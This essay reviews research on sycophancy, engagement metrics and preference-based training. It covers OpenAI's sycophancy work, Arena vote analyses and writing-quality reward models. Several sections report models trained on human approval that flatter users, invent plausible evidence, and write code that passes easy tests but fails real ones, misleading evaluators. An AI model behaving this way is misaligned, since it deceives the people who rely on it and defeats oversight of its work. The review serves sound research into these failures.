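OpenAI was still working on sycophancy about a year after the rollback. In spring 2026, a research lead there listed it among the areas improved in a new version of GPT-5.5 Instant, according to Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality*. Commercial pressure also continued. In October 2025, the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Two months later, Altman called for "better use of user signals" in a memo, according to Tangermann's *Details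 Emerge on Sam Altman's Panic Sweats*.

So the training changes appear to have made the model less sycophantic. It is harder to establish whether the new launch rules work. The real test would be whether OpenAI holds back a version because its testers object, even though users liked it in A/B tests.

### Engagement and benefit

Engagement, or how much people use a product, often goes together with how much they benefit from it, since people return to a tool that solves their problems. But under Meta's measure of continuation, someone who gets a complete answer and closes the app counts as a lost conversation, while someone who has to ask three times counts as engaged. A cliffhanger can also prompt another message without making the answer any better. The news site TechRound reports that in March 2026 OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's use of "teaser-style phrasing", which includes cliffhangers.

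OpenAI wrote in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked, but it treated daily, weekly and monthly return visits as evidence of usefulness. HH also increased daily returns, however, so return visits can't be used to tell a useful answer from a flattering one. The same problem weakens the case for hearts, which Han and colleagues chose partly for their link with retention.

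Heavy use can even be associated with worse outcomes. OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology surveyed more than 4,000 ChatGPT users and followed 981 people for a month. Those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. The chatbot did not necessarily cause the difference, since unhappy people may turn to a chatbot more often. Still, their long hours of use are not evidence that they were satisfied.

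Users' affection for a model doesn't show whether it is good for them. When OpenAI announced that it would retire GPT-4o in February 2026, 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used it every day, which Fortune (2026) estimated at about 100,000 people. One wrote that other models could say "I love you", but only GPT-4o had made them feel it. Such comfort may benefit someone, and it may also keep that person from seeking help or company elsewhere, but a heart reaction would look the same in both cases.

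To measure benefit, a developer has to collect data other than users' approval. It could ask a random sample of users a week later whether the advice worked, or check whether the code ran. To measure harm to wellbeing, it could give some users a less agreeable version for several months and compare their wellbeing with that of other users. Such studies are slow, and the worst harms are too rare to show up in an average. After GPT-5's release, OpenAI found possible signs of psychosis or mania in 0.07% of users. An A/B test would need about 2.4 million people in each group to reliably detect a 10% rise in that rate. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so OpenAI could have run a test that large, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress.

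## When people prefer the less accurate answer

A user who leaves a heart on a false answer may not have noticed the mistake, or may not mind it. In *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses*, Fradkin, Si and Zervas (2026) estimated how much accuracy affects people's choices between answers. They fitted a statistical model to 115,396 votes from 2024 and 2025 on Arena, a public site where people vote between two anonymous models' answers. Accuracy had the largest effect, mostly because people rejected answers that were badly wrong. Smaller mistakes mattered less than a moderate difference in length.

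### How much accuracy counts on Arena

An Arena user types a prompt, reads answers from two randomly assigned models, and then picks one, calls a tie or rejects both. Fradkin and colleagues had a language model, GLM 5.2, score each answer's factual accuracy from 0 to 10. They also recorded thirteen other features, including length, tables, links and emoji. Their formula for the value of an answer to a user is, in outline,

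V = style − w × L(s) + model effect.

The style term adds up the user's tastes for the thirteen features, and the model effect covers whatever else people like about a particular model. L(s) is the value an answer loses by having an accuracy score of *s* instead of 10, and *w*, which averages 1, is how much the user cares about accuracy. The values work like Bradley–Terry scores, so if the user doesn't reject both answers, the probability of choosing A is σ(V_A − V_B). Fradkin and colleagues assumed that a higher accuracy score never makes an answer worse, and estimated the size of each step from the votes.

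The table shows some of the estimated penalties for inaccuracy and how often an average user would choose a fully accurate answer over a less accurate one that is otherwise the same.

| Accuracy score of the other answer | Cost L(s) | Fully accurate answer wins |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 0.13 | 53% |
| 7 | 0.29 | 57% |
| 5 | 0.50 | 62% |
| 3 | 1.3 | 79% |
| 1 | 2.9 | 95% |

An answer that is one standard deviation longer than another (roughly three times as long, judging by the spread of lengths on the site) wins 60% of the time, a gap of 0.39 in log-odds. If the longer answer has an accuracy score of 7 and the shorter one a 10, the longer one is still 0.10 ahead and wins about 52% of the time. Steering can enlarge this preference. If a reward model learns exactly these values and the language model starts out writing both answers equally often, ideal training with a penalty β of 0.1 makes it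 write the longer, less accurate answer 73% of the time.

People who preferred the less accurate answer may still care about the truth. Under its instructions, the AI judge gives a 10 only to answers in which every checkable claim is right, and can give a 6 or 7 to answers with a minor error or an unsupported claim. One answer about China's college entrance exam got a 5. It correctly dated the 2023 and 2024 exams to 7 and 8 June, but added that the exam usually falls on the last weekend of the month. That error wouldn't have mattered to a student who wanted the 2024 date.

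Fradkin and colleagues estimate that 16% of users give accuracy no weight, assuming that nobody prefers inaccuracy. Without that assumption, a model in which 10% of users mildly prefer less accurate answers fits the votes equally well. A model with three groups of users fits better than either. In that model, 35% of users give accuracy almost no weight, 48% give it about one-fifth of the average weight, and 17% give it 5.3 times the average weight. If the costs in the table stayed the same, a fully accurate answer would beat one with a score of 7 only 51% of the time among the 48% group, but 82% of the time among the 17% group. The average of 57% may therefore describe few users. Accuracy also counts for less on prompts where the winning answers tend to be long and heavily formatted.

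The AI judge also makes mistakes. Fradkin and colleagues had a second model, Claude Opus 4.8, rescore a sample of answers. The two judges agreed on whether accuracy was low (0–3), middling (4–6) or high (7–10) for an estimated 81% of answers, but Opus agreed with only 46% of GLM's middling ratings. Random errors in the scores would make accuracy seem less important to users than it is. The analysis also treats every vote as coming from a different person, so the 16% could include people who usually care about accuracy but voted carelessly. And Arena's voters choose to take part, so they may not resemble other users.

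### The best model for the average user

People also disagree about style. The average Arena user chooses an answer with a table over an otherwise identical one without it 54% of the time, but an estimated 42% of users prefer the answer without the table. About 46% dislike emoji, and 9% prefer shorter answers.

To find out how much these differences matter, Fradkin and colleagues collected answers from ten models to 4,916 prompts and simulated 1,000 users with tastes drawn from their estimates. Gemini 2.5 Pro suited the average user best, but a different model was the best single choice for 53% of users. They then simulated software that reads all ten answers and picks one. Its choice beat Gemini's answer 54% of the time when it was given only the prompt, and 65% of the time when it was also given the user's tastes.

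Part of that gain comes from having ten answers to choose from. Picking the best of ten Gemini answers for each user won 61% of the time. Information about the user matters more than a variety of models, since answers from ten models did no better than ten answers from Gemini when the software had only the prompt.

These figures support Gârbacea's argument that pooled scores leave many users with answers that suit them poorly. A developer could also learn much of what it needs from a short history of each user's choices. After 40 simulated comparisons per user, the software won 60% of the time. Describing a user's tastes to Gemini in a few sentences worked better, winning 68% of the time on a smaller set of prompts.

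However, Fradkin and colleagues collected no new human votes. The same formula chose the answers and graded them, so any mistake in it affects both the choices and the grades. They also assumed that a user's tastes stay the same from prompt to prompt, although their data can't separate lasting tastes from passing ones. Links account for 42% of the gain from telling Gemini about users' tastes, but the formula gives a link the same value whether or not it works. A model trained to please users who like links could therefore earn a higher score by inventing references.

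### Why a less accurate answer wins

Votes alone don't explain why people chose a less accurate answer. Suppose raters notice a mistake with probability *d*. They choose the accurate answer with probability *a* if they notice it and *b* if they don't. The accurate answer's share of the vote is then

*d* × *a* + (1 − *d*) × *b*.

If 34% of raters notice the mistake in the less accurate answer, and 90% of them choose the accurate one compared with 40% of the other raters, the accurate answer gets 57% of the vote. It could also get 57% if every rater notices the mistake but most hardly mind it. Better checking would help a great deal in the first case but not in the second, because every rater has already noticed the mistake.

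Steering a model with human judgements may make its answers less accurate for three separate reasons. Raters may not be able to detect an error. They may detect it but care more about something else, such as clarity or reassurance. Or they may choose well, but the reward model learns a shortcut from their choices, such as scoring confident wording highly, and steering then produces confident mistakes that no rater preferred.

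A developer can test for these causes by asking raters to choose, showing them the mistake, and asking again. Suppose that in the leap-year example, 80 of 100 raters first choose the vivid answer B, and 45 still choose it after learning that 1900 was not a leap year. If nobody switched towards B, 35 raters had missed an error that mattered to them, and 45 prefer B despite the error. A wins the informed vote by 55 to 45. If a reward model trained on informed votes still scores answers like B higher, the problem is in the reward model.

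Some people seem to knowingly trade accuracy for other qualities. In Prolific's HUMAINE study, for example, about 17% of decisive votes went against at least one of the voter's own ratings. The experiments below provide more evidence about errors that people miss.

### Confident wording and agreeable advice

In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had one group of crowd workers mark errors in 900 texts, mostly written by models, and another group rate the same texts for overall quality. Refusals to answer lowered the quality ratings most, and factual errors lowered them much less.

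The researchers then gave models hidden instructions to write either in a cautious, uncertain way or "authoritatively, assertively and persuasively". They carefully checked 300 examples for each type of error and compared their results with the crowd workers'. The crowd workers missed factual errors in general, and missed more of them in assertive answers. They reported more factual errors in cautious answers than in ordinary ones, seemingly because they took hesitation as a sign of error. The researchers found fewer factual errors in the cautious answers, apparently because those answers were shorter and made fewer claims.

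Assertiveness had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality ratings. Better answers may also sound more confident, so this doesn't prove that confident wording caused the high ratings. The researchers acknowledged that their checks were not strictly unbiased. They used models that are long out of date, such as Llama 2, so the error rates are weak evidence about current systems, but the finding about how people read is more likely to still hold.

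Flattery can be even harder to notice because the error is about the reader. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. The community had decided that every poster was in the wrong, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

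Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people. In two of them, participants imagined they had written one such post and read a reply that either supported them or agreed with the community. In the third, participants discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. According to their 2025 preprint, the chatbot was GPT-4o, instructed to treat the user's actions either as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" or as the opposite. The table shows the estimated effect of the flattering version, in points on a seven-point scale.

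| | Imagined conflict, 804 people | Imagined conflict, 801 people | Real conflict, 800 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feeling in the right | +2.07 | +1.55 | +1.03 |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −1.34 | −1.04 | −0.49 |
| Quality of the reply | +0.64 | +0.90 | +0.46 |
| Likelihood of using the source again | +0.83 | +0.96 | +0.61 |

Participants gave better ratings to flattering replies, which also made them less willing to apologise. When they wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% of those who had received flattery apologised or admitted fault, compared with 75% of the rest.

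Many participants probably didn't recognise the flattery. The preprint reports that they described the chatbot as objective or fair about equally often in both versions of the experiment. In one of the imagined-conflict experiments, people trusted a reply less when it was labelled as AI-written, but it influenced them just as much. Making the reply sound less friendly didn't reduce its effect on their judgement.

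The imagined conflicts are better evidence about accuracy because the answers can be compared with a community verdict, though only from one Reddit forum. Nobody established who was in the wrong in the real conflicts. The critical chatbot condemned the user's actions whatever the user had done, so a low rating may sometimes have been a fair response to bad advice. None of the experiments had a neutral version, because participants tended to read neutral replies as approval. The results therefore compare flattery with criticism, and the gap between flattery and balanced advice could be smaller. They also cover only a single exchange or conversation, whereas the complaints that led OpenAI to withdraw its GPT-4o update came from people who used the model daily.

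### Training on approval

If people approve of convincing mistakes, a model trained on their approval might learn to make its mistakes more convincing. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two tasks. In the reading task, a model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Evaluators, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In the programming task, a model wrote a program, and experienced student programmers had ten minutes to decide whether it worked, during which they could write tests and run the code. Evaluators in both tasks earned more for correct decisions.

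Wen and colleagues trained the models with reinforcement learning. For the reading task, they tried two reward models, a general one trained on Arena votes and a specialised one trained on people's judgements of such arguments. They had too few human judgements of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. This imitated evaluators in a pilot study, who typically wrote two or three simple tests.

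The table shows how much human approval rose and how often evaluators accepted wrong answers before and after training. Correctness barely rose in any of the three cases.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, general reward model | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Reading, specialised reward model | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
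| Programming, two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task and spent slightly longer on programs from the trained model than on those from the original, so they hadn't become lazy. But the trained model's arguments were more consistent and its invented evidence was more plausible. Its faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the evaluators wrote. One such program passed only 26.8% of the full set of tests. The original model's attempt at the same problem passed 58.3% but failed the evaluator's first test.

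The programming task shows how a score can have high aggregate accuracy without rewarding factual accuracy. The two easy tests correlated with people's verdicts at 0.59, almost as high as the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. The full set of tests, which defined correctness, correlated at 0.49. A developer who picked the score that best predicted human judgement would have picked the one that let more faulty programs through.

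The reading results are less secure. *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, examined the code and found that it had cut the passages so short that, by GPT-4o's estimate, 86–88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models weren't given the passage, so they could reward an argument for sounding right but couldn't check it against the text. In Chandna and colleagues' rerun, the trained model chose the option in the same position, first or second, about 98% of the time.

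They then repeated the training with the general reward model, using full passages, a newer Llama model and some other changes. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and so did the reward model's score. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance, though it didn't fall as the score rose. Access to the full passages therefore explains most of the improvement, while the newer model or another change may have been enough to prevent the decline. They didn't repeat the human evaluations or retrain the model on programming, where the software had cut roughly a third of the problem descriptions short.

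In a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, another version of the critique, Wen and colleagues said that many training systems shorten texts. They had withheld the passage from the reward model to imitate people who don't have time to check a long document. This is a reasonable defence of giving the reward model little information, but a weaker one for the language model, because a developer who wants right answers would normally let the language model read the text that the question is about.

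The human results still show that a steered model can mislead capable people who can consult the passage and have a reason to be careful. The results don't show how often this happens in ordinary training. Chandna and colleagues accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead.

### Friendlier models and more mistakes

Training a model for a quality that people like can also reduce its accuracy, even if nobody votes for a wrong answer. In *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) had chatbot replies from real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone, with instructions to keep the content the same. The training set contained 1,617 conversations with 3,667 pairs of messages, according to their 2025 preprint. They trained five models, including GPT-4o, to imitate the warmer replies.

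The researchers tested the models on general knowledge, common misconceptions, medical questions and conspiracy theories. The warm models gave wrong answers 7.4 percentage points more often on average, and 8.6 points more often on medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief and to 11.9 when the user expressed sadness. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than most of these averages. In an example from the Oxford Internet Institute, where the researchers work, most models label the claim that coughing can prevent a heart attack a hoax, while a warmer model called coughing "an interesting response".

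Several checks suggest that warmth was the cause. When Ibrahim and colleagues trained three of the models on the same conversations in a cold, direct style, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall. The warm models wrote shorter answers, but controlling for length reduced the average effect only to 7.0 points. The warm models did about as well as the originals on standard knowledge and mathematics tests, except for the smallest model on one test, so a developer who ran only those tests could miss the problem. Asking two of the models to be warm, without training them, had a similar but smaller and less consistent effect.

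This is probably because people who write warmly also tend to avoid contradicting each other, and models learn the two habits together from human text. If so, a model trained on the judgements of raters who prefer warmth could become less accurate even if those raters spot and reject every error in the answers they see. But the study used imitation rather than reinforcement learning, and included no reward for accuracy that might have offset the loss. It shows what happens when a developer trains for warmth alone, which gives developers a reason to measure accuracy again after any change of style.

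### Making errors easier to find

The obvious remedy when raters can't detect errors is to give them more time. The reading passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or some 3,800 words, and a person reading 240 words a minute can finish about a fifth of that in three minutes. Even before the reinforcement learning, evaluators misjudged 41–43% of the answers, not much better than guessing. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the answer key.

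Tools help raters only if they reveal the errors that the model makes. The programmers in Wen and colleagues' study could run code, had ten minutes for each program and earned a bonus for being right, but they still accepted nearly half of the trained model's faulty programs. Their own tests were too simple, and the developer could supply harder ones, since the problems came with an average of 34 tests each. For factual answers, the developer could likewise put the relevant source next to each claim, so that raters don't have to decide which claims look suspicious.

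The case for expert raters rests on similar evidence. Hosking and colleagues found more errors than crowd workers did, but they had designed the study and were checking for specific faults. The study shows that careful people measure accuracy better, but not how much their corrected labels would improve a model's answers, because they didn't train a model on them. The programmers also had relevant skills and were still misled. A developer may get more from an expert who writes a good set of checks than from one who reads answers quickly.

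The evidence is strongest for automatic checks. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness itself, the models gave more correct answers, and their remaining mistakes misled people far less often. This method requires a reliable set of tests or an answer key, which many questions lack. Training with two easy tests did harm, because the model learned to write programs that looked as if they worked.

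A shortcut in the reward model needs a different fix. More careful raters wouldn't have helped a reward model that wasn't given the passage, because nothing in its input separated a true argument from a merely plausible one. Chandna and colleagues' rerun is the best evidence that giving both models the full text can solve this. A developer can look for other shortcuts by writing pairs of answers that differ only in wording or only in facts. If a false but confident answer outscores a true but hesitant one, the developer can add such pairs to the training data with the true answer marked as better.

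### Scoring accuracy separately

Better checking won't change the votes of people who notice an error and don't mind it. A developer who does mind has to score accuracy separately and give it its own weight. In the Arena example, an answer loses 0.29 for an accuracy score of 7 and gains 0.39 for its extra length. For the shorter, fully accurate answer to win, the developer would have to multiply the voters' weight on accuracy by more than 1.34. If the less accurate answer were two standard deviations longer, the multiplier would have to be about 2.7, so no fixed weight is enough for every difference in length.

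The separate accuracy score shouldn't come from the people who judge the answer's appeal. Hosking and colleagues showed crowd workers some answers that belonged to a different prompt, and told them to judge factual errors without regard to the prompt. These answers were no less true than the others, but the workers still marked them as less factual. They had probably formed a poor opinion of the whole answer and let it affect their judgement of its accuracy. For the same reason, someone who has just enjoyed an answer is likely to rate its accuracy too highly.

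An AI judge doesn't enjoy the answers it scores, and it can score all of them cheaply. Fradkin and colleagues found that the bands in which their two judges disagreed had no significant relation to length, tables or emoji. This suggests that formatting wasn't misleading one judge more than the other, though both could still share a bias. Disagreement was more common with very long prompts and answers (27% against 17%), which are also the hardest for people to check.

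### Presentation and a minimum standard

One reply is that presentation is part of an answer's usefulness. A true explanation that readers can't follow doesn't inform them, and raters who choose the clearer answer may be right about which one helps them more. Answer B's error about leap years won't affect an ordinary calendar until 2100, while a reader may remember its image of the runner for years. Longer answers can also have more substance. In Ibrahim and colleagues' tests, error rates were about 0.3 points lower for every additional 100 characters.

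The reply is right that accuracy shouldn't be the only score, but its argument depends on what the reader needs, and someone who writes calendar software needs the rule about century years. The argument also doesn't apply when the attractive feature only makes an error harder to see. Unlike a clear layout, which helps readers check an answer, an authoritative tone discourages them from checking. Developers also don't always have to choose between accuracy and appeal. Hosking and colleagues found that one model, Cohere's Command 52B, sounded less assertive than Llama 2 at the same level of rated quality. Answer B could keep its runner and add that most century years skip the extra day.

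A developer can set a minimum accuracy and let people's preferences decide only among the answers that meet it. Han and colleagues similarly proposed counting hearts only for answers that were also helpful.

Fradkin and colleagues didn't test such a rule, but their estimates suggest how it would affect users. GLM scored 6% of the ten models' answers below 4 and 18% below 7. A minimum of 4 would rarely conflict with users' choices, because the average user prefers a fully accurate answer to one with a score of 3 about 79% of the time. A minimum of 7 would more often remove the answer a user would have picked, so it could lower the win rate. It would also depend on the judge's least reliable scores. In the sample that both judges scored, Opus put 37% of the answers GLM had scored as middling in the high band, so people should check answers just below the minimum.

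A minimum accuracy score can also encourage evasion, because a refusal contains no false claims. When Hosking and colleagues told models to be cautious, refusals rose from 3.5% to 24%. Accuracy scores therefore need to penalise answers that leave out what the user asked for, or saying very little will be the safest way to pass.

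## Average taste and the quality of writing

A minimum accuracy score does little to help a developer choose between two short stories, because stories contain few claims to check and readers who agree on the facts of a story can still disagree about its quality. The developer then has to rely on taste, but steering a model by average taste can lead it to write much the same story repeatedly, even though raters preferred each version to the alternative.

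### Why winning stories become alike

If 55% of raters prefer stories that end in a reconciliation and 45% prefer an ambiguous ending, steering with a penalty β of 0.1 can make the model write the reconciliation 88% of the time. No rater approved of that proportion, because each rater only compared two stories. The reward model also scores one story at a time, so a reconciliation scores as highly the hundredth time as the first.

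*Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) cites a 2024 experiment by Doshi and Hauser, in which help from AI raised the ratings of individual stories but made the stories more similar to one another. *The Reader is the Metric* (Marco, Gonzalo and Fresno, 2025) cites another 2024 study, which gave a text a lower originality score if a program could piece together more of it from snippets on the web. Professional authors scored 66.2% higher than language models, and training on human preferences lowered the models' scores by about 30%.

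### Raters' taste for the familiar

Psychologists have known since the 1960s that people tend to like things more when they meet them often, and later work found that text which is easy to process also seems truer and better. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, argue that raters therefore favour typical text, a tendency they call typicality bias. They write an answer's score as

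score = quality + α × ln π₀(y),

where π₀(y) is the probability of the text under a model that has had only its first training, and α measures the strength of the bias.

The estimate of α comes from 6,874 pairs of answers in HelpSteer, a set of human ratings. Both answers in a pair had the same prompt and correctness rating. Raters tended to find the more predictable answer more helpful, with an α of 0.57 or 0.65 depending on which model supplied the probabilities. The bias is mild, since an α of 0.57 gives the more predictable answer about 57% of the votes when its tokens are typically 1.65 times as probable as the other's. Some of this preference may be justified, because equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and clear sentences may also be more predictable.

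Putting this score into the solution for ideal training gives probabilities proportional to

π₀(y)^γ × e^(quality/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

Without the bias, γ is 1 and two equally good stories keep their original proportions. The bias raises γ above 1, which increases the more familiar story's share. For example, if the model originally writes a familiar story three times as often as an equally good but unusual one, a γ of 2 raises the ratio to nine to one.

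The measured α has to be divided by the answer's length before it goes into this formula, because Zhang and colleagues measured predictability per token and the formula uses the probability of the whole answer. For answers of 100 tokens, 0.57 becomes 0.0057, and with β at 0.1, γ is about 1.06. Even a γ this close to 1 has a large effect, because whole answers differ enormously in probability. For the pair that splits the vote 57 to 43, this γ multiplies the odds of the more familiar answer by about 17.

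Researchers disagree about how much variety a model loses before it is trained on human preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) cites work in which training on worked examples preserved variety and direct preference optimisation reduced it. After direct preference optimisation, for between 40% and 79% of TruthfulQA questions, all the answers to a given question had much the same meaning. This is weak evidence of a problem, because a model should answer consistently when a question has a right answer. *Large Language Model Failures from Hallucination to Homogenization* (2026) cites evidence that every stage of training reduces variety, including training on worked examples. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* found that worked examples can leave a model either too uniform or too varied, depending on the model and the data. All three papers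 agree that training on preferences tends to reduce variety.

### How alike the outputs are

In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) collected 50 answers from each of 25 models to each of 100 open-ended prompts. They measured the similarity of each pair of answers with a program that scores unrelated texts near 0 and identical ones 1. In 79% of cases, a model's answers to the same prompt had an average similarity above 0.8. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82. Two versions of Qwen wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models repeatedly compared it to a river.

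In a later critique, *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026), Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues point out that answers to the same prompt share a topic and format, so they look similar whatever ideas they contain. Even among pairs that expressed different ideas, 20–32% had a similarity above 0.8. The original study's pairs exceeded that threshold two to three times as often, so some similarity remains unexplained, but nobody had collected human answers for comparison. Time was also one of the least varied of the twelve topics they tested. A river appeared in 80.5% of their 750 metaphors about time, alongside many rarer images such as pickpockets and glaciers.

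*StoryScope* (2026) includes human writing and examines storytelling as well as style. Stories by five models resembled each other and differed clearly from human ones. A program given only narrative features, such as plot choices, scored 93.2% out of a possible 100% at telling the two groups apart. This is better evidence that models draw on a narrow range of stories, though it can't separate the effect of human votes from that of the rest of their training.

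### Edits in place of votes

A vote also gives a developer little idea of how to improve a story, since the two versions may differ in dozens of ways. For *Can AI writing be salvaged?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) therefore paid professional writers to edit what models had written. The researchers first had GPT-4o turn each of a set of published paragraphs, mostly fiction from the *New Yorker*, into a question. Three models then answered 1,057 of these questions, in 205 words on average.

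In a first study, eight writers edited 200 paragraphs and named the faults in their own words. The researchers condensed the 50 names into seven faults: clichés, needless explanation, purple prose, poor sentence structure, lack of detail, awkward wording and inconsistent tenses. Then 18 writers highlighted weak passages in the full set, rewrote them, labelled each fault, and scored every paragraph out of ten before and after editing. They made 8,035 edits, or nearly eight per paragraph. The writers earned $4 a paragraph, while the Skywork team paid $0.10 to $0.70 per comparison.

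In *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025) used a larger version of this collection, with 1,282 pairs, to train reward models for writing. They assumed that an edited paragraph was better than its original. Each of the 1,000 training pairs supplied four examples. Two showed both paragraphs, once in each order, with the edited one marked as better, and the other two showed each paragraph alone with its writer's score. The most accurate reward model could both choose between two paragraphs and score a single paragraph from 1 to 10.

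They tested it on 4,729 judgements of writing quality from five datasets. The table compares it with an earlier Skywork reward model and with Pangram, a program that detects AI-written text. Choosing at random would score 50%.

| Pairs | Writing reward model | Skywork | AI detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human and AI texts, experts | 99.8% | 90.3% | 100.0% |
| Long stories, experts | 80.6% | 68.1% | 72.6% |
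| Paragraphs from the editing study, experts | 72.6% | 54.2% | 56.5% |
| Two human writers, experts | 67.3% | 34.0% | 47.3% |
| Arena answers, crowd votes | 51.0% | 55.8% | 48.4% |
| Average | 74.3% | 60.5% | 65.0% |

The same Skywork model scores 93% on RewardBench, where the worse answer often breaks an instruction or contains an error. Skill at spotting such faults evidently transfers poorly to judging prose. The averages in the table overstate how well all three programs judge quality, because a program can do well on the first row just by telling human from AI writing. The detector, which isn't designed to judge quality, scores higher overall than Skywork. Without the first row, the writing reward model averages 67.9% and Skywork 53.0%.

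*Beyond Correctness* (2025) found a similar weakness using 1,800 pairs of creative texts, after removing answers with factual or grammatical errors and pairs with large differences in length. Four ordinary reward models averaged 52.7%. A model that writes out its reasoning before choosing scored 81.8% on the English pairs, but two others of that kind scored only 56.8% and 62.5%, so reasoning doesn't reliably fix the weakness. The exact average for the ordinary models is doubtful because two of them have the same English score in seven of the eight genres, which looks like a copying error.

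### Choosing the best of twenty revisions

To test whether the writing score was useful in practice, Chakrabarty and colleagues had GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B write 100 drafts of fiction, non-fiction and marketing copy. They had trained both models on the writers' edits, so that each could list the weak phrases in a draft, rewrite them and insert the new versions. They ran each draft through this process 20 times, discarded any revision that scored below the draft, and kept the highest-scoring revision and another picked at random.

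Nine professional writers then ranked the draft and the two revisions, with three writers judging each set. The best-scoring revision had an average rank of 1.58, the random one 2.09 and the draft 2.26. The random revision was only slightly better than the draft, so most of the improvement came from choosing well among the revisions.

An individual writer was also more likely to prefer the higher-scoring of two versions when the score gap was larger. The writer preferred it 55% of the time when the scores were within half a point of each other, and 80% of the time when they differed by more than three points. A developer could therefore keep the original draft unless a revision scores clearly higher.

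Only professional writers ranked these revisions, and the same reward model predicted Arena's crowd votes no better than chance. The crowd may have judged more than the prose, and Arena answers can be ten times as long as the paragraphs the reward model was trained on. Even so, a developer can't assume that a reward model trained on experts' edits will raise the win rate among ordinary users.

### Whether lay readers agree with experts

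Published comparisons of AI and human fiction seem to contradict each other, and Marco and colleagues suspected that differences between readers were the reason. They combined five datasets with 1,471 stories and 101 readers, and modelled what each reader valued. The readers fell into two groups. One, mostly lay readers, gave more weight to readability and elaborate sentences, while the other, mostly critics and writers, gave more to a range of themes, varied rhythm and changes of emotion.

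Business students preferred the AI text 57.6% of the time, literature students 23.0%, and two panels of experts 13.1% and 2.2%. These figures exaggerate the difference between readers, because the groups read different texts. The business students compared text from a small language model with text by average writers, while the experts compared text from larger models with work by an established novelist or with stories from the *New Yorker*.

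In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books*, Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon (2025) avoided this problem by giving both groups the same kind of excerpts. Three AI models and writers from leading US creative writing programmes wrote excerpts of up to 450 words imitating 50 well-known authors. The judges were 28 people with the same training as the writers and 516 university-educated general readers, none of whom knew who or what had written each excerpt. The researchers also trained ChatGPT on the complete works of 30 of the authors, one author at a time. The table shows how often each group chose the AI excerpt as better written. The first row converts the paper's odds ratios into percentages.

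| | Trained writers | General readers |
|---|---|---|
| AI given instructions and examples | 27% | 57% |
| AI trained on the author's books | 58% | 70% |

Experts and lay readers disagreed about ordinary AI prose but agreed about prose from specially trained models, though lay readers liked it more than experts did. *Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (2026), which used majority votes, also found that such training shrank the gap between experts and lay readers from 38.7 percentage points to 6.7.

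Agreement about the quality of ordinary AI prose was also higher among the trained writers (0.41) than among general readers (0.08, barely above chance). The 57% is therefore an average across people who hardly agreed, and steering magnifies slight preferences like this one. Chakrabarty and colleagues attribute the low agreement to diverse tastes, though some of it could also be due to carelessness.

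Many readers can't tell which poems are by people. *The author is dead, but what if they never lived?* (2025) cites a 2024 study by Porter and Machery in which non-experts identified the source of poems only 46.6% of the time. In *Creating a digital poet* (2026), 50 humanities students and graduates attributed 54% of established poets' work to a human, and 52% of the poems by a model developed in a poetry workshop. Readers who can't identify a poem's author can still have a firm view of the poem. Porter and Machery's readers also rated the poems, and according to Marco and colleagues, they often preferred the AI-generated poems to those by canonical poets.

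### Expert taste as one group's taste

Agreement among experts doesn't show that they are right, because people who took similar courses may have learned to dislike the same things. All 18 writers who edited the full set of paragraphs had a graduate degree in creative writing or were working towards one, and all were between 26 and 35. One of the seven faults is based on the rule that writers should show and not tell. That rule suits contemporary literary fiction better than fairy tales, which may repeat themselves on purpose and end by explaining their moral.

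A writer's prestige can also affect the scores. For a later analysis, Chakrabarty and colleagues added human writing to the reward model's training data. They gave every paragraph by an award-winning author a 10 and every published paragraph by a creative writing student a 7.5, without asking anyone to rate them. The retrained model's median scores were 8.9 for award-winning authors and 4.8 to 6.6 for language models given prompts with little detail. The award-winning authors may well have written better, but the model was trained on scores that assumed they had.

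After the AI was trained on an author's books and lost its usual habits, the experts chose its prose more often than not, so they weren't simply loyal to human writers. The same training raised general readers' preference for AI prose from 57% to 70%, so the two groups' tastes can't be wholly opposed. But the training changes much more than the number of clichés, so these results don't prove that general readers dislike everything on the experts' list.

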